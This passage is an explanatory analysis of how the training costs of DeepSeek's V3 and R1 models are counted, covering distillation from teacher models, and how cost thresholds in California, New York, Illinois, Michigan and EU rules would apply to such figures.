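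The difference between full cost and final-run cost also shrinks for later developers. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the money goes into exploration, a competitor who learns what worked can get the same result for a fraction of the original cost. They therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

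Lambert applied the same reasoning to V3 in Interconnects, writing that DeepSeek's cost figure would be true at face value if the company had released all of its training data and code. DeepSeek instead published the weights and a detailed report, so a newcomer could skip some of the experiments but would still have to assemble the data and write much of the code.

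## Deciding whether teacher models and base models count

A developer can build a new model using training that it or someone else has already paid for. It can distill a teacher model into a new one, called the student, or further train a base model, which has been through pre-training but not post-training. Either way, the new model may need very few GPU hours of its own because most of the computing happened earlier. DeepSeek used both methods for V3 and R1, which share a base model. Adding the two models' costs with that base model included in each gives almost twice what DeepSeek spent on them.

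### How V3 and R1 helped to train each other

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples that several teacher models helped produce. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek started the math, code and logic examples with answers from "an internal DeepSeek-R1 model", which were accurate but too long and poorly formatted. It then trained an expert model for each subject to combine R1's accuracy with a more concise style, and these experts wrote the final examples. For creative writing and simple questions, an older model, V2.5, wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

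R1, in turn, started from V3's base model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe four main steps:

1. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model and rewarded correct answers. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
2. R1-Zero wrote solutions, which V3 and human annotators cleaned up. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of them and then used reinforcement learning again.
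3. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 other examples, some of them from V3's own post-training data.
4. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3's base model on all 800,000 examples and finished with more reinforcement learning.

The released R1 can't have been V3's teacher, because DeepSeek needed V3 and V3's data to make R1. The teacher must have been an earlier version of R1, and the V3 report does not identify that version's base model. If the base model was V3's own, its pre-training is already included in the $5.576 million, but pre-training an older base model would be an extra cost.

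### What R1's training cost

The $294,000 that DeepSeek disclosed for R1 in September 2025 uses the same $2 rental price as V3's figure.

| Item | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 per GPU hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The GPU hours match the description of the runs. DeepSeek used 512 GPUs for both, training R1-Zero for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80 hours. Guo and colleagues also say the R1 run took "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours and add $16,000 to the cost.

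The $294,000 total leaves out the cost of V3's base model, as The Decoder pointed out in *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. It also leaves out trials on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. CTV News called the $294,000 much lower than the figures reported for US rivals, but those figures may cover all of a model's training, while the $294,000 covers only the last stage of R1's.

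DeepSeek's published costs include a teacher model for R1 but not for V3. R1-Zero, which was a teacher for R1, accounts for more than two-thirds of R1's published cost. R1's cost table also lists 5,000 GPU hours for creating the fine-tuning data, as much as V3's table lists for all of post-training. V3 was fine-tuned on almost twice as many examples, though they were probably shorter, so its 5,000 hours probably don't include the computing used to create them.

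Epoch AI earlier estimated that R1's added training cost about $1 million, assuming 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question. It took the question and answer counts from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them its biggest source of uncertainty. R1-Zero's training actually had 10,400 steps with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or 5.3 million answers in total instead of 524 million. Correcting only the number of answers in Epoch AI's formula would have given a cost of about $10,000 for R1-Zero, a twentieth of the disclosed cost. But the answers were probably longer than the 4,000 tokens Epoch AI assumed, and the chips probably ran far less efficiently than in pre-training. These errors partly canceled out, but they may not when an outsider estimates another teacher's cost.

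### Adding the two models without counting anything twice

V3 and its teacher, R1, share a base model whose pre-training and context extension cost $5.566 million at $2 per GPU hour. V3's total of $5.576 million and R1's total of about $5.86 million both include that amount, so adding them together to account for the teacher counts the base model twice.

| Sum | Total |
|---|---|
| V3 as DeepSeek reported it | $5.58 million |
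| V3 plus R1's added training, as disclosed | $5.87 million |
| V3 plus R1's added training, as Epoch AI estimated it | $6.58 million |
| V3 plus all of R1, with the base model counted twice | $11.44 million |

The safest method is to list every training run behind a model and add each run once. V3's total is then about $5.87 million, using R1's disclosed cost for the unnamed earlier version. R1's total is the same, because R1 drew on V3's post-training data. The two lists contain the same runs, so DeepSeek's spending on both models together was also about $5.87 million. Adding the two totals to get the company's spending would count every run twice.

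### The distillation loophole

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for measuring a model's cost or compute when a law depends on either. Developers would count all the technical costs of making a model, including training a teacher model, but not salaries or hardware purchases. If teachers didn't count, a developer could train an expensive teacher, distill it into a cheap student and report only the student's cost.

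Casper and colleagues use V3 as their example. They wrote before R1's cost was known and concluded that V3 had really cost "much greater" sums than the reported $6 million. The R1 cost disclosed later doesn't support that conclusion. Counting R1's added training raises V3's total by about 5 percent, or 18 percent with Epoch AI's estimate. V3's other teachers would add something, and V2.5 could add a good deal if its full training cost were counted. But R1, the teacher they name, was cheap, so V3 is a poor example of how much money the loophole can hide, though it shows well how the loophole works.

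An inexpensive teacher model can still improve the model trained on its outputs. When DeepSeek tested the R1-based examples on V2.5, the model's score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 percent on a set of math problems and from 31.1 to 37.4 percent on a coding test. Its math answers also became about twice as long. DeepSeek did not run the same test on V3, so the size of V3's gain is unknown.

Excluding a teacher model understates the cost of its student by whatever part of the teacher's cost isn't already in the student's total. For V3 and R1 that part was small, probably because the two models shared a base. If Meta had instead used Llama 3.1 405B to teach a separate model as cheap as V3, a figure for the student alone would leave out 92 percent of the combined cost, since the teacher cost $61.7 million at $2 per GPU hour. If a lab kept such a teacher for internal use, the teacher's cost might never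 be published. New York's legislators wrote a separate $5 million test for distilled models with such cases in mind.

Training a teacher model that has other uses is a joint cost, like research. DeepSeek wanted R1 as a product and would have trained it anyway, so using it to teach V3 added little cost beyond the computing needed to generate the examples. But lawmakers who use cost as a sign of what a model can do have reason to count the teacher, because the student benefits equally whether or not the teacher is also a product.

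Counting teacher models also requires deciding where to stop. V2.5 generated answers that V3 was trained on, but for R1 it generated test cases that checked whether programs worked. It seems reasonable to count some of V2.5's training toward V3's total, but to count toward R1's total only the computing V2.5 used on the test cases. Casper and colleagues accept that some such ambiguity is inevitable.

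### Cheap students on expensive base models

DeepSeek's own distilled models show how low a published price could be. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama series, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. They give no cost for these runs, but we can estimate it roughly with the FLOP formula. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and each model went through them two or three times. At V3's speed per GPU and $2 per GPU-hour, fine-tuning would cost between $125 and $190 for the smallest model and between $5,900 and $8,800 for the largest.

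A journalist could truthfully report that someone had trained a reasoning model for less than $200, but that price would leave out the pre-training of the Qwen model, the $5.87 million behind R1 and the cost of writing the examples. For the largest student, Epoch AI's comparison of Llama 70B models with V3 implies that the base model alone took about twice as much computing as V3. At V3's training speed and GPU price, that would cost more than $10 million, over a thousand times the cost of the fine-tuning.

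Such a price is still useful to someone who already has the base model and the examples, both of which may be free to download.

### Open models that a developer gets for free

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out models and datasets that others have released openly and that are free to obtain. They argue that the original costs are often impossible to trace, and that an open model sets a baseline because anyone can already have its capabilities without effort.

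Without an exception to this rule, a developer could release a base model, treat it as a free public resource and count only the later training. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should still count their own recent releases, such as those from the six months before work on the new model began. They define "developer" to include companies in a formal partnership, so that partners could not avoid the count by splitting the work.

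The cost counted for R1 depends on who trained it. DeepSeek released V3 less than a month before R1 and was already working on R1-series models, so it would have to count the base model, for a total of about $5.9 million. An unrelated company that downloaded V3's base model and trained it in the same way would count about $294,000, about a twentieth as much, even though the resulting model could be identical.

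The difference makes sense for measuring what each company added, but it is awkward for finding powerful models, because a little further training can change a model greatly. On AIME, an American math competition for high school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training that cost $202,000. The floor argument covers what V3's base model could already do, but not that improvement. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the problem and mention a failed California bill with a second threshold for further training, but they make no recommendation.

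The six-month window is also easy to wait out. A developer that released a base model in January and began its next model in August would count none of the base model's cost. It might also dispute when the next model "began", since small experiments start long before a large run. A longer window would be harder to wait out, but it would also make developers count the cost of models that everyone else has been using for free.

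### Teachers behind a rival's paid interface

A developer can also buy answers from a competitor's model. Casper and colleagues would count these purchases. The fees are on the invoice, and the developer could use the market price of computing to estimate how much computing produced the answers.

The fees for a teacher model's answers may be small compared with the cost of training the teacher. At the prices Epoch AI listed in early 2025, 4.3 billion tokens of output would have cost about $9,500 from R1 and $259,000 from OpenAI's o1. Discarded wrong answers would add to the cost. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had reason to keep o1's reasoning steps secret, because fine-tuning on a limited number of such steps can turn a base model into a competent reasoner. Fees cover part of the provider's training costs, much as GPU rent covers part of the cost of the chip. But a student model will still look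 cheaper if its developer buys a teacher's answers than if the developer trains the same teacher itself.

In January 2025, press reports said that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek might have used OpenAI's models as this kind of teacher, training R1 on their outputs. This remains an allegation. DeepSeek replied in the supplement to the R1 paper that it had trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pre-training. It added that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

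That reply is about pre-training, but distillation usually happens in post-training. For R1's post-training, Guo and colleagues describe examples written by DeepSeek's own models. This conflicts with the allegation, but outsiders can't inspect the full dataset. The commentary behind *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* faults the R1 study for not disclosing its training data clearly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* also quotes DeepSeek as saying that it obtains proprietary datasets under signed agreements with other companies. Casper and colleagues would count any fees for data used in V3 or R1, because those would be purchases.

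In 2026 Anthropic made a broader accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, which the writer Gwern summarizes in *‘DeepSeek’ directory* as more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. If each conversation had produced as much text as an average example in R1's fine-tuning data, the output would have cost about $5.1 million at o1's price. Anthropic's prices and the real lengths may have been different, and the three companies would have shared the bill. Still, fees on that scale would be comparable to the cost of V3's final run, and a count of GPU hours would not include them.

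The OpenAI answers that DeepSeek found on ordinary web pages are even harder to price. DeepSeek paid nothing for them, so under the exemption for free resources they would add nothing to the cost of V3. Any other figure would be a guess, because nobody can say how much they improved the model.

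## Applying a cost figure to a legal trigger

California's legislature in 2024 and New York's in 2025 passed AI safety bills whose main test included a training cost of more than $100 million. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York replaced its cost test in 2026 with one based on revenue. DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen far outside both bills however its cost was calculated. For a model trained with thirty times as much computation, whether the law applied would have depended on the costing method.

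### The test in California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to write safety protocols, assess the risk of mass casualties and hire outside auditors. The final text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It would have covered a newly trained model if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the developer reasonably assessed that this computing cost more than $100 million at "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

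The cost defined in the legal text was close to the final-run rental cost. A company that owned its chips had to price them at cloud rates, so it could not report a lower cost than a company that rented. The definition excluded salaries, data and the purchase of a cluster. On the natural reading, it also excluded ablations, because they train other models. It was less clear whether a failed attempt at full size counted, because the text did not say when the training of a model begins.

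The bill's first duties applied before training started, so a developer had to forecast the cost. It would already know the price per GPU hour but would have to estimate how many GPU hours the run would use.

Under a second test, anyone who fine-tuned an existing covered model had a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. At the speed of V3's training, that many operations take about 24 million GPU hours, which cost $49 million at $2 an hour. The $10 million condition would have changed the result only at GPU prices below about 41 cents an hour.

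The same amount also caused trouble in the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative", which was a copy or modified copy of a covered model. The original developer kept some responsibility for derivatives. The final definition included copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a covered model nor a derivative, which legislators can hardly have wanted. An earlier version of the definition, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), had no dollar amount and so included every cheap modification.

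Supporters of the bill were also imprecise about which cost the bill counted. The committee correctly wrote of models that cost $100 million in computing power to train, but Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that such models would cost at least $100 million "to develop". Development costs include much more than the computing power for training and are usually much higher.

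### Three versions of New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with nearly the same test. New York State Assembly's *A. 6453* is the bill as introduced, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) is the version that passed in June 2025. The third version, the Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 text and replaced it with a new article.

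| | As introduced | As passed, June 2025 | 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing that counts toward cost | "compute used in training a model" | compute used in "the final training run" | No cost test |
| Price | Average US cloud prices at the start of training | Average published US cloud prices at the start of training | None |
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | The same | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
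| Model distilled from a frontier model | Always a frontier model | A frontier model if it cost over $5 million | No separate test |
| Large developer | Has trained one frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total | Has trained one frontier model and spent over $100 million on them in total | Has trained or begun training a frontier model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
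| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5 and 15 percent of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

An intermediate version from the New York State Senate added the word "published" and replaced the percentage fines with fixed amounts. The words "final training run" first appeared in the version that passed.

Those words exclude abandoned attempts. Suppose a developer ruins a $60 million run with a software error, repeats it successfully for another $60 million, and exceeds 10²⁶ operations each time. Under the introduced wording, the state could have argued that training the model cost $120 million. Under the passed wording, the cost is $60 million, so the model isn't a frontier model.

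The legislature did not define a training run, though, so a developer could argue that pre-training is the final run and post-training is separate. Excluding post-training would remove 0.2 percent of V3's cost. It could matter much more for a model with the proportions of DeepSeek-V3.2, whose post-training budget was more than 10 percent of its pre-training cost. If pre-training such a model cost $95 million, post-training would bring the total to more than $104 million. The 2026 amendment resolves this for the count of operations by adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run.

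The word "published" also affects the result, because posted prices are usually higher than those in private contracts. In late 2024 the composite index was almost twice DeepSeek's $2. A developer might argue that a published survey of private contracts also counts. Neither state's text specified a type of chip or a length of contract, so "average" had several defensible meanings.

The definition that passed requires the cost of compute to be calculated using cloud prices, so an owner of chips can't report its amortized cost instead. Without that requirement, an owner might read the definition's opening words, the cost "incurred to pay for compute", as money actually spent.

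### DeepSeek-V3 under the 2025 text

V3 does not meet the main test for a frontier model because its pre-training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the required number. Even at $100 per GPU hour, which would have brought its cost to $279 million, V3 would not have been a frontier model. SB 1047 would also have excluded it because it used too few operations.

Counting the experiments as well as the final run would still leave V3 below the limit. If the final run made up only a tenth of V3's development computing, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's final runs in 2024, and the experiments used their chips as efficiently as the final run did, the total would be about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the limit. Pre-training V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's 2026 models, took only about a tenth of the limit.

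The distillation test looks more likely to apply to V3, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on answers from an internal R1 model, and V3's published cost is just above $5 million. But the test has several conditions, and a model must meet all of them.

| Condition | Does V3 meet it? |
|---|---|
| The teacher is itself a frontier model, with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No. No known DeepSeek model comes close |
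| The teacher is larger than the student | No, if the internal R1 had the same base as V3. DeepSeek has not identified that base |
| The student has similar or equivalent capabilities | Arguable, since the teacher was better at reasoning |
| The training is a form of supervised learning | Yes, for the fine-tuning on R1's answers |
| The student's compute cost exceeds $5 million | Yes for the whole run ($5.576 million), no for post-training alone ($10,000) |

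The first condition alone excludes V3. The cost condition would have mattered only if V3 had learned from a much larger model that met the frontier definition, such as a rival's.

In that case the state and DeepSeek could have disagreed about the cost by a factor of more than 500. DeepSeek could have argued that its cost was $10,000, because distillation took place in post-training. The state would have had the better argument, because the clause refers to the compute cost of the model that distillation produced, and the definition of compute cost refers to a model's final training run. For V3 that run most naturally includes pre-training. The total falls below $5 million only at prices under $1.79 per GPU hour, and published prices in late 2024 were higher.

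The answer is different for a company that downloads a finished base model and distills a teacher model into it. DeepSeek spent less than $9,000 at rental prices on fine-tuning its largest Llama-based student, while pre-training the base cost Meta more than $10 million at V3's speed and price. The 2025 text treats compute cost as a cost "incurred" and assessed by "the person doing the training", so the downloader would probably count only its own compute cost. Two equally capable students could then fall on opposite sides of the $5 million line, depending on who trained the base.

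Even if V3 had met every condition, DeepSeek would have had no duties under the act. The act's obligations apply to large developers, which must have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. At $5.576 million each, DeepSeek would have needed eighteen such models. The distillation test therefore mattered mainly for companies that had already trained a $100 million model. The 2025 amendment eased the rules for those companies. As introduced, the bill would have counted a $200 distillation of a frontier model as another frontier model that needed its own safety protocol, but the passed version excluded such cheap distillations.

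### A run of 10²⁶ operations

The costing method starts to matter once a model passes the operations test. Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10²⁶ operations on H800s, at the 343 trillion operations per second per GPU that V3 achieved.

1. V3's chips performed about 1.23 × 10¹⁸ operations per GPU hour, so the run takes about 81 million GPU hours. A cluster of 50,000 GPUs would finish it in about ten weeks.
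2. At $2 an hour, the final-run rental cost is $162 million.
3. Dividing $100 million by 81 million hours gives $1.23. At any lower hourly price, the cost stays below the trigger.

The table prices the same GPU hours by the methods from the V3 dispute. Only the rental rows follow the legal texts.

| Method | Cost per GPU hour | Total | Over $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite rental index, late 2024 | $3.91 | $317 million | Yes |
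| DeepSeek's rental price | $2.00 | $162 million | Yes |
| Full ownership cost from Patel and Nishball | $1.42 | $115 million | Yes |
| Ownership cost for a large cloud company, July 2026 | $1.17 | $95 million | No |
| Half of DeepSeek's rental price | $1.00 | $81 million | No |
| Hardware and energy, by the method of Cottier and colleagues | $0.97 | $79 million | No |
| Half the rental price, with experiments added | Not applicable | $178 million | Yes |

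The ownership rows show why a law that referred only to "training cost" would be hard to apply. The run falls $21 million below the trigger under Cottier and colleagues' method but $15 million above it under Patel and Nishball's fuller count of ownership costs. Both are reasonable ways to charge for an owned cluster. The two legislatures avoided choosing between them by requiring cloud prices.

The last row multiplies $81 million by 2.2, the median factor for experiments from Cottier and colleagues. This gives a full development cost of about $178 million, which puts the model well back above the threshold. With their lowest factor, 1.2, the total would be $97 million, so a developer that ran few experiments would stay below the threshold until staff costs were added.

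Speed matters as much as price. For any chip, the rental cost of 10²⁶ operations is:

cost = 10²⁶ ÷ (operations per second per GPU × 3,600) × hourly price

At $2 per GPU-hour, the cost drops below $100 million once each GPU averages more than 556 trillion operations per second. That is 28 percent of the H800's peak in 8-bit arithmetic, which is demanding but not absurd. A developer that reached this speed would not have to comply, while a slower competitor training the same model with the same number of operations would. The cost test therefore rewards efficient engineering regardless of how dangerous the model is.

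### Why "and" can only narrow the law

Both states joined the two tests with "and", so a model was covered only if it passed both. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations was exempt whatever it cost, and one trained with more was exempt if its computing cost fell below the threshold. The cost test could therefore only remove models from the group that passed the operations test.

California's bill originally had no cost condition. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi, describes the 2024 amendment that added one, which he called "The Big Flip". The earlier version applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and to any model expected to match what that much computation would have achieved in 2024. As algorithms improved, developers would need fewer operations to reach that level, so the bill would have applied to more and more models. The amendment replaced the capability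 comparison with the $100 million condition. After that, cheaper computing would gradually narrow the bill's reach.

Zvi expected this to begin within the year. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. V3's training figures suggest that the forecast was early. For the run to cost $70 million at $2 per GPU-hour, each GPU would have to average about 790 trillion operations per second, more than twice V3's speed. At V3's speed, the run would cost about $138 million even at the low one-year H100 rental prices of October 2025. At those prices, a run as fast as Nvidia's benchmark for Llama would have cost about $96 million, so a run on a very well-tuned cluster could have qualified for the exemption.

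SB 1047 would also have raised the $100 million limit each year from 2026, in line with California's consumer prices. With annual inflation of 3 percent, the limit would reach $116 million after five years, and the run in the example would stay under it at any price below $1.43 an hour, instead of $1.23.

From 2027 a state agency could also change the number of operations, but not the dollar amount, which greatly weakened its power to lower the operations limit. At $2 an hour and V3's speed, $100 million pays for about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the agency had lowered the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵, the level the European Union uses, models between 10²⁵ and 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations would still have been exempt because they cost too little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the legislature might have to change the dollar amount itself if a 10²⁶ run became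 cheaper than $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for "and". The committee used the $100 million condition to reassure startups, which had heard that the bill would burden them. As computing gets cheaper, an operations limit alone will eventually apply to small companies, whereas a dollar limit will keep exempting them. Zvi disliked the amendment but agreed that it made it plainly false to claim that academics and small businesses would have to comply.

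He also thought the practical loss would be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and developers of weaker models could already claim what the bill then called a "limited duty exemption". The committee's amendments abolished the exemption later that month, so his second reason no longer held. After that, a developer whose model cost $101 million could no longer claim an exemption, while one whose model cost $99 million had no duties under the bill.

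### What the total of $100 million leaves out

New York's 2025 text set a $100 million threshold twice, once for a single frontier model and once for a developer's total spending on frontier models. Under the text's definitions, the second threshold does not cover companies that spend heavily on research without training one very large model, although it appears to.

The total is the sum of compute costs for frontier models only. Compute cost means the cost of a final training run, so the total excludes experiments, failed runs and staff, as does the cost of a single model. A company could spend $1 billion on experiments and train three models for $90 million each, and its total would be zero, because none of the three costs enough to qualify as a frontier model.

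The second test makes a difference only for a developer whose frontier models are all distilled. An undistilled frontier model costs more than $100 million by definition, so any developer that has trained one has already passed the total.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024. The 2025 text would have counted at most the tenth of this that went to final runs. OpenAI would still have passed the threshold easily if GPT-4.5 exceeded 10²⁶ operations, since that run alone probably cost several hundred million dollars. But a smaller company with the same proportions could spend $900 million a year on research computing, with only $90 million of it going to final runs.

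The wording as introduced would have made little difference here. "Compute used in training a model" might have included a failed attempt at a frontier model, but an ablation on a model with a few billion parameters is not part of training a frontier model under either version.

### Fines based on training cost

Training cost would also have capped some penalties. The final text of SB 1047 allowed fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For the 10²⁶ model at $2 an hour, the maximum fines would have been about $16 million and $49 million.

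The committee's June 2024 summary described fines based instead on the cost of developing the model, excluding labor. With the median factor for experiments, that would have raised the maximum fines for the same model to about $36 million and $107 million, before any data costs. The state would also have had to examine the developer's books. Zvi welcomed the use of market prices for fines as protection against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's practice of arranging costs so that a successful film shows no profit. Here, a developer would have wanted to make its costs look low.

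New York's bill, as introduced, capped fines at 5 or 15 percent of the total compute cost of all of a developer's frontier models. The developer would have had to report that total to the attorney general each year, so understating it would have lowered the developer's own maximum fine. Fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million, which are 5 and 15 percent of $200 million, later replaced the percentages. This change lowered the maximum fine for developers that had spent more than $200 million on final runs and raised it for those that had spent less.

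### Laws and bills since 2025

The newer state laws have dropped training cost as a trigger. New York took its revenue threshold from SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, according to Morrison Foerster's guide *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The definitions in SB 53, which CounselStack reproduces, combine a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois enacted the same two thresholds in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law and New York's amended act both take effect on 1 January 2027.

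The revenue test determines which companies have the heavier duties. Even with no revenue, a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some obligations in New York, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious safety incidents. The amended act therefore covers the cheap 10²⁶ run that the 2025 text did not cover, whatever its GPU hours cost.

Some bills still use cost triggers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, notes that American bills often pair a count of operations with a threshold for either computing cost or revenue. One Massachusetts bill uses computing cost, copying SB 1047's test almost word for word, while another, *Senate No. 2630*, uses revenue.

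Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or had a compute cost above $100 million. Because meeting either test is enough, the cost test can only widen the definition. At $2 per GPU-hour and V3's training speed, it would add models above about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and more expensive computing would lower that threshold.

The same bill protects developers of frontier models from liability for catastrophic harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they publish a safety protocol and meet its other conditions. A developer just below 10²⁶ operations might therefore prefer a high estimate of its compute cost, which reverses the usual incentive. Under SB 1047, for example, a developer just above 10²⁶ operations would have preferred a low estimate.

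Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes closest to V3. According to the Michigan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the bill's definition of a large developer includes having built a foundation model with computing power that cost at least $5 million at prevailing market prices. Gander Newsroom, a regional news outlet, also reports a figure of $100 million a year and presents either amount as enough, but under the official summary a developer must meet both conditions. Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) reported poor prospects the month after the bill was introduced, and *HB 4668* (2025), from the bill tracker LegiList, shows it in a House committee as of March 2026.

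V3's training cost exceeds the $5 million threshold at DeepSeek's price of $2 per GPU hour, but falls short at prices below $1.79. If V3 meets that threshold, whether DeepSeek would be a large developer depends on what counts toward the $100 million. If all spending on developing foundation models counts, as Gander Newsroom's description suggests, Lambert's estimate of about $500 million a year for the whole company is well above the threshold. If only the computing that went into finished models counts, DeepSeek would have to train eighteen models like V3 in a year to reach it.

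## Writing a cost rule that can be audited and is hard to evade

A cost trigger works only if developers know what to count and an outsider can check that they counted it. Casper and colleagues proposed principles for such a rule in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, had published a shorter list in 2024, and the European Commission issued guidelines a few months after Casper and colleagues. The Forum and the Commission count computation rather than dollars, so a legislator who uses their lists for a cost trigger also has to put a price on the computation.

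### What Casper and colleagues would count

The seven principles of Casper and colleagues are meant to make gaming harder, to avoid discouraging developers from reducing risks, and to give consistent results across companies and countries. Under these principles, a developer adds up the technical costs of developing a model, not just those of the final run. Private teacher models, purchased data and answers bought from a rival's model count. Free public models and datasets do not, unless the developer or a formal partner released them recently.

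"Development" here excludes labor and hardware purchases, so even this broad count is less than the full cost of development. For V3, the excluded labor may have cost more than the final run.

Leaving labor out makes the rule easier to audit, because nobody has to decide what share of an engineer's week went to V3. But a lab whose employees write training examples by hand would then report a lower cost than one that buys the examples or generates them on GPUs.

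### Three sets of counting rules

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends ways to count the operations in a training run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do the same for the EU's AI Act. Under that act, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations has extra duties unless it can show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding.

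| Does it count? | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes | Not addressed | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Discarded branches | Yes, as a technical cost | No | No, if only the engineers learned from them |
| Recomputation to save memory | Yes in dollars, because it takes GPU time | No | No |
| Training a teacher | Yes, unless the teacher is free to the public | Not addressed | No |
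| Estimates | Market prices can stand in for unknown computing | Approximations may change the total by less than 5 percent | Any method, if accurate to within 30 percent |

The entries for Casper and colleagues on branches and recomputation follow from their general rule, since both activities use paid GPU time. Developers recompute when they delete intermediate results to free memory and calculate them again later. Someone counting operations can leave out the repeated calculations, but someone counting GPU hours includes them automatically and would have to time them to remove them.

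Synthetic data is text that a model writes for use in training. Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 has to count all 100. The rule would hardly change V3's total. Suppose V3's 1.5 million fine-tuning examples were as long as R1's, a model of V3's size wrote them, and DeepSeek generated ten for each one it kept. The extra work, excluding attention, would be about 5.9 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.2 percent of pre-training.

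*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research center, proposed a narrower test. It would count data generation only if it depends on the current state of the model in training, as when a model learns by playing games against itself. The answers R1 generated for V3 could also train other models, so generating them would probably not count.

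The Forum leaves out discarded branches because their information does not explicitly enter the final model. The Commission does not mention branches, but it excludes work that improved a model only by teaching its engineers something. If a developer averages a branch's weights into the final model, the Commission counts that branch's training.

The most consequential disagreement is over how to count teacher models. The Commission counts the computation a teacher uses to write private answers, but not the teacher's own training. A developer could train a student with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and distill it from a teacher trained with a hundred times as many. The student would stay below the EU's limit as long as writing the answers took fewer than 10²⁴ operations. A cost trigger that copied the Commission's list would therefore reopen the distillation loophole.

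The margin allowed for estimates also grew during drafting. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 percent, as the Forum does. The final text allows 30 percent. This matters for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose pre-training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, 3 percent below the limit of 10²⁵. With a 30 percent margin, the true number could be from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.26 × 10²⁵. The formula also leaves out attention and post-training, which could easily add the missing 3 percent.

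In its final guidelines, the Commission multiplies 6 by the total number of parameters and the number of tokens only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Applying this formula to V3, which is not dense, would wrongly give six times the limit instead of a third of it. The AI Office's draft had specified active parameters.

These rules may not last. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In July, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) also listed new guidance on general-purpose models. A developer should therefore check for later text before relying on the 2025 list.

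### How a count goes wrong

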